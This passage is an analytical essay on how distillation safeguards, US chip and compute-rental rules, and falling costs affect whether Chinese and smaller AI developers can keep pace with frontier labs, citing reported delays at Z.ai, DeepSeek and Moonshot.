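Better evidence comes from the delays Chinese developers faced after OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it missed the date partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says that DeepSeek's flagship model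 has stalled too. If these companies could have produced equally useful training data themselves at the same price, the safeguards wouldn't have delayed them.

A follower can get around the safeguards by distilling another company's models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta since OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Leaders can fully protect a capability only if every company that has it blocks distillation, or if they keep their best models to themselves.

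### The chip restrictions of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence to provide Chinese customers with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in overseas datacentres. Chinese developers had used these datacentres to access Nvidia chips without importing them. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but people familiar with the matter told reporters that it expects the gap to be 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

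If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot's progress would be half as fast. The best models gain about 14 index points a year, so a company that had been keeping pace and then improved at half that rate would fall behind by about seven points, or six months, every year. It would fall behind more slowly if the longer interval between releases made each one better.

How strongly this supports (b) depends on how much of its compute Moonshot rents abroad. If it rents half, losing that compute halves its pace, so progress is roughly proportional to compute. If it rents nine tenths, the company expects to keep half its pace with a tenth of its compute, which would mean good researchers can make up for much of the loss. The 12-month figure is also a forecast that unnamed sources made within a week of the rule taking effect, and the company was losing access to its usual teacher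 models at the same time.

Z.ai may already have found a partial substitute for scale. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets the model perform like ones with two to three trillion. If that is true, better methods replaced a three- to fourfold increase in model size. Z.ai still wanted a bigger model, however, and planned GLM-5.5. The new rule could delay its launch into 2027.

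Earlier export controls were a weaker test than they appear, because Chinese companies got round them by renting chips abroad and may also have bought smuggled ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Developers who seemed to do well without advanced chips may have had more of them than official figures suggest. If the government enforces the new rule, the next year of Chinese releases will be much better evidence of what developers can achieve with less compute.

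### What projects of different sizes can afford

A person with one gaming graphics card can run open models that trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's review of 2025. A start-up with a few million dollars can adapt such models, test new ideas on small ones, or train a model that matches the leaders' models from a year or two earlier. A skilled company with tens or hundreds of millions can stay within months of the leaders, at least while it can learn from their models.

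Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and more than 20 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A new company with Anthropic's 2023 budget could probably build something far better than Anthropic's 2023 models, but it could no longer be the first to reach a new level of capability.

Falling costs therefore weaken proposition (a) only if a large private company pays to develop AGI in an ordinary economy, because if nobody can afford to be first, there is no AGI for others to copy. Once one company has done it, others could probably match it within a year or two for a small fraction of the cost, without waiting for a boom.

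Followers with cheaper models could make (a) more likely by reducing what leaders earn. A company that spends billions on a new capability has perhaps four to ten months before an open model offers something similar. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. If most customers waited for the cheaper model, investors might stop funding the development of new capabilities.

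So far this hasn't stopped the leaders' sales from multiplying. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, explains that customers keep paying for the best closed models, even as older capabilities become cheap, because those models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Leaders can keep funding larger systems as long as each new model does something customers will pay for that followers can't yet match.
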